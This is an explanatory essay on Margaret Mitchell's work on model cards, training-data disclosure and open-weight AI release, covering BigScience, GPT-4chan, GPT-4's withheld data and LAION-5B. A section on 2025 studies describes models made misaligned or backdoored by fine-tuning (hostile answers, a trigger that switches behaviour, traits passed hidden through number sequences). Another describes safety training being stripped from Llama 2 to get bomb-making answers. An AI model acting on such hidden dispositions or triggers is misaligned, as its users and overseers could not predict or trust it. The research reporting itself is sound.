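# Margaret Mitchell on openness, transparency and open-weight AI models

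## 2018–2022: Model cards and the first open releases at Hugging Face

Margaret Mitchell is a computer scientist who works on AI ethics and on how developers should document and release their models. Mitchell is best known as the first author of the paper that introduced model cards, short documents that state what a model is for, where it fails and how well it performs for different groups of people. Since 2021 Mitchell has worked at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets for download. The company has a commercial interest in open release, so its position needs to be treated separately from Mitchell's. The papers Mitchell wrote with many colleagues also need separate treatment.

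A language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, even if its developer keeps the training data and code private. The developer can't see what people do with the downloaded model or take it back. An open-source model comes with enough of its weights, code and information about its data for others to study, modify and rebuild it, though people disagree about how much is enough. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), one proposed standard, includes a model card and a data card among the components of an open release.

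A Harvard profile records that Mitchell took a PhD in computer science at the University of Aberdeen and later joined Microsoft Research. Mitchell worked there on software that describes images for blind people. In *Oversight of AI* (2024), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell dates a change of direction to 2015. Mitchell had fed the system photographs of an oil depot explosion that wounded dozens of people, and it commented on how great the scene was, because its training data leaned towards cheerful remarks. Mitchell moved to Google in 2016, founded its Ethical AI team and hired the researcher Timnit Gebru as co-lead. Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell early in 2021. Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*, an interview from later that year, links both dismissals to a disagreement over a paper on the dangers of large language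 models. Google disputes that account.

### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They objected that people discovered a model's faults only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and a buyer could not have learned this from the accompanying documents. The card has nine parts, which the paper illustrates with a model that detects smiles in photographs.

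| Part of the card | What the developer writes there | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version and type, the licence, a contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Purposes and users in mind, and uses out of scope | Finding smiling photos, cartoon effects, help for blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
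| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could change performance, and which of them the developer tested | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, their preparation | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
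| Training data | The same for the training data, where possible | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, advice to users | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

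The proposal centres on breaking down results by group, since a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. Mitchell and colleagues take this argument from older industries. Car makers introduced crash dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts, and drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women. Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of groups, citing a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories, so a check by sex or race alone would have found nothing.

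The smile detector's four error rates all lie between 0.04 and 0.14. The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that the detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that it labels as smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the same for "not smiling" verdicts. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, while men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. The paper therefore advises against using the model on a diverse audience. Different rates matter to different people, since those who run a surveillance system want few false negatives, while those under surveillance want few false positives.

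The card is a mild example. It omits skin type, the factor behind the failures that the paper opens with, because CelebA had no skin type labels. The card does state this gap.

The proposal is less strict about training data. Ideally, a card describes the training data as fully as the test data. Where the data is proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, Mitchell and colleagues ask only for "basic details about the distributions over groups in the data" and anything else that helps readers judge what biases the model might have. Their second example, a card for the comment-scoring tool Perspective API, lists the training data as proprietary but names the kinds of source (comments from forums such as those of Wikipedia and the *New York Times*) and explains that crowdworkers labelled the comments as toxic or not. Companies also do not have to reveal their training techniques, so a closed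 model can have a complete model card. In 2018 Mitchell and colleagues asked for transparency but not open release, which probably made their proposal much easier for companies to adopt.

Mitchell gave the Senate another reason for the format. Google gave promotions and raises to people who launched things, and foresight about harm was hard to fit into that routine. So Mitchell and colleagues turned the practices they had been urging, such as thinking through a system's intended use, into "artifacts that could be launched". In Muller's *Machine Learning Experts*, an interview on Hugging Face's website, Mitchell tells the same story and credits the underlying idea to Gebru, who was then developing datasheets for datasets, modeled on the specification sheets that come with electronic hardware. Both accounts are Mitchell's own recollections. The paper gives a different incentive, that cards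 help potential users choose between models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found a moderate effect on downloads.

Making ethics launchable lets a thin card count as a launch just as well as a thorough one. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they also recommend outside audits. They hope that people harmed by a model will use its card to seek remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than those people.

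### What "democratizing" meant

When Mitchell joined Hugging Face in August 2021, it had about 60 employees. A few large companies and the research groups they funded controlled the most powerful language models. Hugging Face offered free software for building and running models, along with pre-trained models to download and customise. Its mission, as quoted in EqualAI's *Dr. Margaret Mitchell*, was "to democratize good machine learning". Here, "democratize" meant letting more people use and adapt the technology, not giving the public a say in what developers built.

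Tech Brew asked Mitchell whether wider access might also speed up the harm. Mitchell responded by discussing BigScience, a research collaboration separate from the company, where colleagues had invited Mitchell to lead data governance, and asked how anyone can consent when developers scrape their data from the web. This didn't resolve the interviewer's concern, though Mitchell also expressed interest in slowing the technology down and regulating it. Mitchell's goal for the first year was to make documentation of models and datasets so normal that leaving it out would seem strange. The five-year goal was a right to contest, which would let people object when a developer trained a model on their text. Mitchell acknowledged that nobody knew how to remove such text from a trained model, or even how to find it.

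### BigScience: openness with conditions

BigScience began in May 2021, with Hugging Face and the French language-technology community as founding members, and ran for a year. More than 1,200 people registered. A French public grant paid for time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The main product was BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, trained on 46 natural and 13 programming languages (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022). The model's paper, *BLOOM*, lists Mitchell among the major contributors and in the groups for data, evaluation and broader impacts.

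Anyone could download BLOOM, which made it an open-weight model, but it was released under a Responsible AI License, which allows copying and modification but forbids certain uses. Its makers deliberately chose these restrictions, so BLOOM did not meet the standard of conventional open-source software licences, which do not limit what the software is used for.

BigScience disclosed much more about its training data than most developers did. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), which Mitchell co-authored, describes a range of disclosure in earlier projects, from the GPT-3 paper of 2020, with "no details at all" on how its developers processed the text, to projects that published their filtering rules, code and data. ROOTS contains 498 datasets with 1.6 terabytes of text. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62 per cent of it, and the rest came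 from a filtered crawl of the web. Any three people fluent in a language could have it added if they took on the work of choosing sources. The languages were still unevenly represented. English makes up about 30 per cent of the corpus, while the Niger-Congo languages, 21 of the 46, share 0.4 gigabytes.

Le Scao and colleagues report that the project could distribute only 223 of the corpus's 498 components, given their licences, the privacy risks and agreements with the original owners. Users had to commit to the BigScience ethical charter before they could access the released part. Researchers who needed the rest could apply through a form. Outsiders could therefore learn in detail what BLOOM was trained on, but they could not rebuild the full corpus from public downloads alone.

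Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning behind this in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, on which Mitchell is the last author. They propose an international organisation in which the people who write, own or appear in language data would help decide how it is used. The eight values they set out include privacy, a share in the rewards, and "autonomy, consent and contestation", meaning that individuals and communities can control whether their language enters a public resource. Contestation requires deletion, which conflicts with openness. If researchers may copy a dataset freely, removing a person's text from the original achieves little, since old copies can circulate for years. Jernite and colleagues conclude that deletion works only where users can work with the data without spreading their own copies. They therefore call consent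 and contestation "difficult if not practically impossible" in public dataset repositories, and they name Hugging Face's among them.

Hugging Face employees published this about their own employer's product, which shows that Mitchell was already far from supporting unlimited openness. In Muller's interview, Mitchell describes the aim as letting people use and examine big data "without having it proliferate all over the world". Much of the plan was not carried out. BigScience ran out of time to establish the organisation before training began. Instead, it asked some providers for permission, kept sources separate so that it could trace them, and released each on its own terms.

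### GPT-4chan

BigScience had a year to work out its conditions, but in June 2022 Hugging Face had to improvise some in four days. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-J, a freely available language model, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. Mellor (2022) reports in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that Kilcher let ten bots running the model post there about 30,000 times without telling the board's users. Kilcher then put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

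On 3 June, the day Kilcher's video appeared, the safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner alerted Mitchell on Twitter, according to The Gradient's chronology (2022). Hugging Face initially left the model up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained in KCramer's discussion *Decision to Post*, on the model's page, that the model card and the video warned clearly of the problems, the company had switched off the tool for trying the model in a browser, and researchers might learn something from it. He also called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". By 7 June the company had hurriedly added an access gate, and soon afterwards it blocked all downloads. Delangue confirmed the block to Vice for *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one of them had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

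Kilcher challenged critics to name one concrete harm from GPT-4chan that GPT-2 or GPT-J could not also cause. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Andrey Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient, replied that Kilcher had saved would-be harassers real work by doing the fine-tuning for them. Kurenkov has the stronger argument about the effort saved, although the 4chan dataset was public and remained so. Oakden-Rayner wanted researchers to register, describe their project and sign an agreement, as they do for sensitive medical data. BigScience was already asking for something similar with ROOTS. Hugging Face had no such process ready for models, and one of its staff, Lewis Tunstall, admitted that Kilcher had contacted the company before the upload and that it should probably have asked for a delay.

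Mitchell's documented role in this is small. Oakden-Rayner addressed the tweet to Mitchell, and a user whom another participant calls "@meg", probably Mitchell, defended holding the debate in public on the model's page: "The model is open; so too is the discussion around it." Delangue announced and defended the company's decisions.

The model card for GPT-4chan was accurate. In it, Kilcher predicted that the model would produce hate speech and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits, though he had already deployed it on a public forum. Delangue then cited that warning as a reason to keep the download available. Although the page was disabled, the same platform hosts frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a later reworking of GPT-4chan on a newer model, with access limited to vetted researchers and safety teams.

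## 2023: GPT-4 and the objection to undisclosed training data

BigScience had disclosed each source of BLOOM's training data, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's when it launched the model in March 2023. GPT-4 was a closed model that outscored earlier language models on standard tests. OpenAI's 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) consists largely of test results and an account of the model's risks. It describes the pre-training data in part of one sentence, as publicly available data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from others. OpenAI said it was withholding the architecture (including the number of parameters), the hardware, the computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

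Withholding the training data made even GPT-4's test results hard to verify, because a model that has seen the questions during training may score well from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions, so it also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, had accidentally been included in the training set, and OpenAI dropped those tests from its results. It had also put some of the practice problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into the pre-training data. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM-8K, against 57.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed all of this, but only someone who holds the data can run such checks, so readers had to trust that the company had found everything.

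### The first reactions

Ben Schmidt, then a vice-president at the AI company Nomic, was among the first to post the paragraph about what OpenAI was withholding. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, complained that the company was disclosing nothing about the contents of its training set, which is only a slight exaggeration. The Verge's reporter Vincent quotes Schmidt's practical objection in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Schmidt would not trust a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow, and people who cannot see GPT-4's training data cannot tell where it has a similar gap.

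William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, was less critical of OpenAI. Falcon accepted that the company had every commercial right to keep its methods secret, but thought that doing so set a bad precedent, because outside researchers could not propose fixes for a system they knew nothing about. The linguist Emily Bender wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was ignoring the most basic ways of reducing risk. Sasha Luccioni, a colleague of Mitchell's at Hugging Face, told Vice that it was hard for a scientist to rely on results that outsiders could not verify or replicate. Luccioni also wanted figures for the emissions from training and the hours human evaluators had worked.

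Mitchell's comments to the press soon afterwards dealt with GPT-4 only as a benchmark for other models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. This was even harder to judge because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power behind it, so outsiders could compare other models with it only by test scores.

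### The "Stochastic Parrots" statement

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper at the centre of the dispute at Google. Mitchell co-wrote it and appears on it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper urged developers to spend money on curating and documenting datasets "rather than ingesting everything on the web". It also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers don't document a dataset as they collect it and it grows too large to document afterwards.

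On 31 March 2023 the paper's four listed authors replied to the letter through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls for regulation that focuses on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The four wanted the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, two things OpenAI had just withheld. They also wanted people always to know when they were encountering synthetic media, and wanted builders to be accountable for what their systems produce.

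They named "massive data theft to create products that profit a handful of entities" among the present harms, as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. This gives disclosure a purpose unrelated to predicting a model's behaviour, because a writer cannot object to a company's use of a book without knowing about it.

The four accused the letter's writers of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that citing a paper meant only that its authors endorsed the sentence in question, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The institute also said it recognised present harms such as discrimination and concentrated economic power. The two groups disagreed less about remedies than about risks, since the letter also asked for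 watermarking of synthetic media and for outside experts to audit safety protocols. But the four wanted disclosure from every company building such systems, regardless of how powerful the next system might be.

### From the data to the behaviour

The joint statement is short. Mitchell gave her own fullest account of the reasoning in her September 2024 Senate testimony, where she presented it as the first of four "gaps" in how the industry develops AI.

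1. Training fits a model to its data. Mitchell compares this to pressing dough into a mould.
2. If the data contains something, the model will therefore be able to produce something similar. A model trained on images of children can probably generate images of children, and the same goes for instructions for hacking or for building bombs.
3. Someone who knows the data can predict such harms before release, when there is still time to change the data.
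4. The same person can check a developer's claims about what the model worked out for itself.
5. Developers can also work in the other direction, starting from an intended use and choosing data to fit it.

Mitchell admits that the science behind this is immature. Developers have no standard practice for measuring what is in a training set, and researchers know too little about how particular inputs change a model's outputs. Mitchell therefore asked the Senate to fund controlled experiments on how changes in the training data affect a model's behaviour, repeated as the model grows. Mitchell also asked it to require documentation of training data, with sensitive material going only to independent parties under a non-disclosure agreement.

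The testimony is more conciliatory than the 2023 statement. Mitchell told the senators that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about existential risk need largely the same solutions. Mitchell thinks a model is most likely to activate weapons and lie about it if its training data contains something similar.

The second step is much safer for showing what a model might do than for showing what it can't. Few researchers doubt that models can learn what is in their data, but it doesn't follow that they can do only what their data shows. An auditor needs that stronger claim to rule a behaviour out, and Mitchell notes that researchers disagree about it.

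### Bengali, and two meanings of "training data"

Mitchell's example of an unchecked claim is about PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022. Google wrote in a blog post that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", and presented its ability to translate between them as impressive for that reason. Parallel sentences, which have the same meaning in two languages, are the usual training data for machine translation. Mitchell doubted the claim, arguing that developers rarely have a rigorous understanding of their own data.

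The public heard a stronger version of the claim, that an AI system could translate Bengali without ever having seen any. Mitchell told the Senate that this was "simply not so", and anyone could refute it by reading Google's paper on PaLM, which lists Bengali as a small part of the training data. The narrower claim about parallel sentences is harder to check, because a list of languages does not show how many web pages contain the same text in two languages.

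Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) did that check using Google's data in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They found more than 30 million translation pairs in PaLM's training data, across at least 44 languages, that nobody had put there on purpose. When they trained smaller models without such pairs, translation got substantially worse, but the difference shrank as the models grew. Mitchell was right to distrust casual statements about what is absent from a model's training data. Google may still have been right that a large enough model needs few examples of translation. Outsiders could not have settled either question because they did not have the data.

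Mitchell also warns that developers can describe their data in misleading ways. A language model first learns from pre-training data, which makes up most of what it sees, and developers may then adapt it with a much smaller set of fine-tuning data. A company can publish the fine-tuning data, say it has been transparent about its "training data", and keep the pre-training data secret. Developers may also say a method needs "no data" when they mean that it needs no fine-tuning data. Learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used on GPT-4, works only on a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text.

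By Mitchell's reasoning, most of a model's information about explosives or hacking comes from pre-training. Fine-tuning may train it to refuse questions about them, but a reader who sees only the fine-tuning data will see the refusals and learn little about the information the model gained in pre-training.

### Three experiments from 2025

Other researchers have since run the kind of controlled experiment that Mitchell asked for. Mitchell took part in none of the three studies below.

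In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous material out of pre-training prevents a model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text useful for making biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to find suspect documents and a second model to judge them. The filtering increased the computation by less than 1 per cent. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks but much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

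The researchers then tried to undo the effect by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The models withstood this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pre-training. This is good evidence for Mitchell's view, including the part that is harder to show, because detailed knowledge that was absent from the data was largely absent from the model. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. An auditor who knows the pre-training data can therefore tell what knowledge the model has built in, but still has to check what it can look up.

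Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) got a far less predictable result in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives insecure code without any warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. Neither the original GPT-4o nor a version trained on secure code gave such answers, and they almost disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

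Someone who read the 6,000 examples would have predicted insecure code and little else. The hostile answers may draw on something the model absorbed in pre-training, which would partly justify the comparison with a mould, but this is a hypothesis that no auditor could have used in advance. Another result from the same study supports disclosure. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if the prompt contained a particular trigger, it also gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present. Someone reading the training data could have found this trigger, which a tester without the data would probably never have tried.

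*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), poses an even harder problem for anyone who hopes to judge a model by reading its data. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing everything except numbers, they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the sequences. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In another experiment, the teacher had become hostile after training on insecure code. Its students gave hostile answers to about 10 per cent of open questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

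The effect largely vanished when teacher and student came from different original models, and the mathematics suggests why. Suppose both start from the same parameters and training changes the teacher's by a small amount *d*. The teacher's outputs then shift by roughly *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step towards those outputs, its parameters change in proportion to *JᵀJd*. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is proportional to *dᵀJᵀJd*, the squared length of *Jd*, so it is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any material, including numbers, therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different starting point, because its *J* is different.

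So a full copy of the number sequences would not reveal the problem, but a note of which model wrote them might at least raise suspicion. Mitchell has long asked for dataset documentation, and such a note would fit if that documentation covers how a dataset was made as well as what it contains. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, makes a similar complaint about the laws in California and the European Union that require summaries of training data. Orr argues that a list of contents does not show the practices and reasons behind a dataset.

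The last two studies concern dispositions that fine-tuning created, whereas *Deep Ignorance* concerns knowledge. Mitchell's reasoning works well for knowledge. For dispositions, disclosure helps testers decide where to look, but they still need to test the finished model.

### OpenAI's case for secrecy

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision to Vincent the day after the launch. He said that nearly the whole company had worked on GPT-4 for a very long time and that many rivals wanted to build the same thing. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI was withholding details of the data because it feared copyright claims, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. This is a serious point, because choosing and mixing data takes expensive trial and error, and a competitor who could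 read the result could skip much of that work. A company also can't withdraw the information once it is public.

On safety, Sutskever argued that models would become powerful enough to do great harm, and that the early habit of sharing research had been a mistake: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a talk from the following month, he imagined a model that could set up a biological laboratory by itself, including renting the space and hiring the technicians. He said that releasing such a model would be obviously irresponsible, wherever exactly one drew the line. He also said that GPT-4 had not reached that level and that competition was the main reason for secrecy at the time. He acknowledged that openness guards against concentrated power, and that wider study of the models would teach people more about them.

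Mitchell has a good reply to the commercial argument. Independent parties can inspect the data in confidence, so competitors need not see it. OpenAI partly accepted this when it promised independent auditing and further technical details for selected outsiders, but it would choose the outsiders itself, while Mitchell wants a legal requirement. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but still told Vincent that individual companies should not be making these decisions.

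Sutskever's safety argument applies only partly to disclosing training data. His laboratory example is a reason not to distribute a powerful model, which closing Mitchell's first gap would not require. Detailed instructions for assembling the data could help a well-funded group build a comparable model, so some of his concern applies to disclosure too, though confidential inspection would address much of it. The concern hardly applies to disclosing whether the data includes private records or pirated books. Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked if OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

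Confidential inspection does little for Schmidt's users, however, because they would have to rely on an auditor's summary to judge where GPT-4 was likely to fail. Mitchell does not say how much a public summary could reveal without giving away the technology, and OpenAI did not offer one. In May 2024 Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a university scorecard on the company's transparency, still gave GPT-4 a zero for disclosing the licences of its training data.

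## 2023–2024: Open release, its harms and concentrated power

Sutskever worried about letting people download the most powerful models, and TIME put a similar worry to Mitchell in a 2023 interview. It asked how much of AI's danger comes from concentrating power in a few hands and how much from giving small bad actors more power than before. (The magazine disclosed that its owner, Marc Benioff, also ran Salesforce, an investor in Hugging Face.)

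Mitchell answered only the second half, saying that "bad actors will bad act" whether the system is open or closed. Mitchell said that some of the most effective attacks had happened within closed systems because more people use them, and that people constantly look for weaknesses in open systems and fix them. Someone who generates malicious material on a personal computer also needs another service, such as a social media platform, to spread it widely, and Mitchell wanted the safeguards there. Mitchell agreed that malicious people can make bad things with open-source software, but was "not sure that there's a net harm".

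The point about distribution is strong for propaganda, which achieves nothing without an audience. Closed models have also done harm. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency, they produced the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 and the imitation of President Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire. But someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate can do harm without a large audience, by sending it to a few friends. The comparison with fixing software is weaker still, because people install fixes to protect themselves, while someone misusing a model has no reason to switch to a safer version.

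### Between open and closed

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, also from 2023, set out how the company would handle risky uploads. Its nine authors are listed in descending order of contribution, with Irene Solaiman first and Mitchell sixth, so it is a better guide to company policy than to Mitchell's own views. They admit that openness means "less risk control", but reject an "all-or-nothing" view of release. Any user can flag a model or dataset. The company may then make it less visible, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access. Hugging Face had improvised some of these steps for GPT-4chan a year earlier. They set no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before each step applies, because the company judges harm case by case.

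In its *Written evidence (LLM0019)* to the UK Parliament, Hugging Face also described "ethical openness" as an approach that requires many kinds of safeguards. Stricter rules on release would leave the company with less to host.

Mitchell gave a similar answer on 17 September 2024, testifying in a personal capacity before a US Senate subcommittee. When the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked how senators should think about open source, Mitchell described "a gradient of openness", on which developers choose how open to be based on the risks they can foresee (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Mitchell had helped build gates at Hugging Face that can require people to give personal information or show a training certificate before downloading a model.

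A gate controls only who gets the model from that page, and an approved user can still pass a copy to others. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as evidence that developers struggle to enforce limits on who may have the weights.

### What a developer cannot take back

David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, spoke right after Mitchell. He told the senators that when a company releases open weights, "you never get them back", and that no AI law should exempt such models.

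Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, gives the full argument. He concedes that people can trick a closed model into misbehaving, but argues that its developer can see the misuse, close the account, limit how much each user generates and repair the weakness. The developer can do none of this when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, and that person can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Meta released Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use. Other developers soon made "Llama 2 Uncensored", with the safety features removed, and Hugging Face hosted it. One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and got "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers about building a bomb and killing as many people as possible.

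Developers of closed models can also run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous answers. A later essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, points out that classifiers give no protection in an open model, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

Harris wanted a pause on new open-weight releases until removing the safeguards cost about as much as training a similar model. He also wanted regulators to license higher-risk models, open or closed, and to make hosts such as Hugging Face partly liable for misuse. He suggested counting a model as higher-risk if it had more than 10 billion parameters or cost more than $100,000 to train, thresholds low enough to include BLOOM. He accepted that some open-weight models pose no threat.

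Harris and Mitchell agree about data. Harris would require developers to disclose their training data and to leave out material on biological and chemical weapons, though he warned that users could add it back by fine-tuning. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments later showed that this is harder than he feared, at least for models of modest size. Careful choice of pre-training data may therefore be the most durable safeguard for an open-weight model.

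### LAION-5B

The clearest test of openness in these years concerned LAION-5B, a dataset of links to billions of captioned images on the web, published by the nonprofit LAION. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse.

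Accounts differ on how many child sexual abuse images the dataset contained. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) gives 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. The Stanford Internet Observatory's notice, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, gives the figure as "hundreds of known images". At the Senate hearing, Blumenthal said "thousands of known images", which fits the suspected total but not the confirmed one.

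Openness helped to expose the problem because anyone could download LAION-5B and examine it. Outsiders could not do the same with a closed developer's dataset, so the discovery is no evidence that closed datasets are cleaner. The researcher David Thiel led the Stanford work, which built on earlier studies by Abeba Birhane and others, according to Cybernetic Forests' *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI*. The Stanford group worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and reported the links to police, according to Fortune (2023). LAION withdrew its datasets.

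But because the dataset was open, the links had also spread to everyone who downloaded it. LAION had some warning. 404 Media later quoted LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, as having written that distributing a link to such an image "can be deemed illegal". LAION eventually put a cleaned version online, but it could not clean the copies people already had or the models they had trained.

The company Runway removed one of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face in August 2024, days after Harris asked why it was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Harris told the senators that Hugging Face had chosen not to take down other versions of the model, though he said he did not expect Mitchell to answer for the company. Mitchell replied that they hadn't known this, and called it "very important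 information for me to know". Hugging Face's 2023 policy already allowed it to disable access, so if Harris was right, the company could have acted but still hadn't nine months after the Stanford report.

Mitchell also said that researchers who search a dataset for abuse images may break the law by doing so, and that cautious filtering can remove innocent material. Mitchell asked for government help, perhaps in checking Common Crawl's output before anyone trains on it. Common Crawl is an organisation whose copies of the web supply much of the data for machine learning.

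Removing the illegal images might not have been enough. According to a passage from the Stanford study that 404 Media quotes, a model may produce abuse images by combining what it has learned about children and about sex. The confirmed images probably still influenced the model, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly. An auditor who checked only for illegal files would miss the risk from combination, so Mitchell's idea of predicting harms from data requires checking the legal material too.

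### How much risk does a release add?

Whether Stable Diffusion did a "net harm", in Mitchell's phrase, depends partly on its marginal risk, the measure behind Kilcher's defence of GPT-4chan. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk and worked through two cases. The group included employees of Hugging Face and Meta, but not Mitchell.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without consent |
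|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states seek flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms remove known images |
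| Evidence of added risk | No known successful attack using an open model | Non-experts can make images of a chosen person; many documented victims |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models on their own systems | Models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Misuse of models already released will continue |

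They judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. Those omissions don't prove that the risks were small. The method cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of, and it does not weigh risks against benefits.

NTIA used a similar test for its report, which President Biden had ordered in October 2023 and which drew on 332 public comments. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights added to the risk from closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights that were already public. The last condition is a problem because each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could add up to a large risk without any single release looking dangerous. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of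 unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

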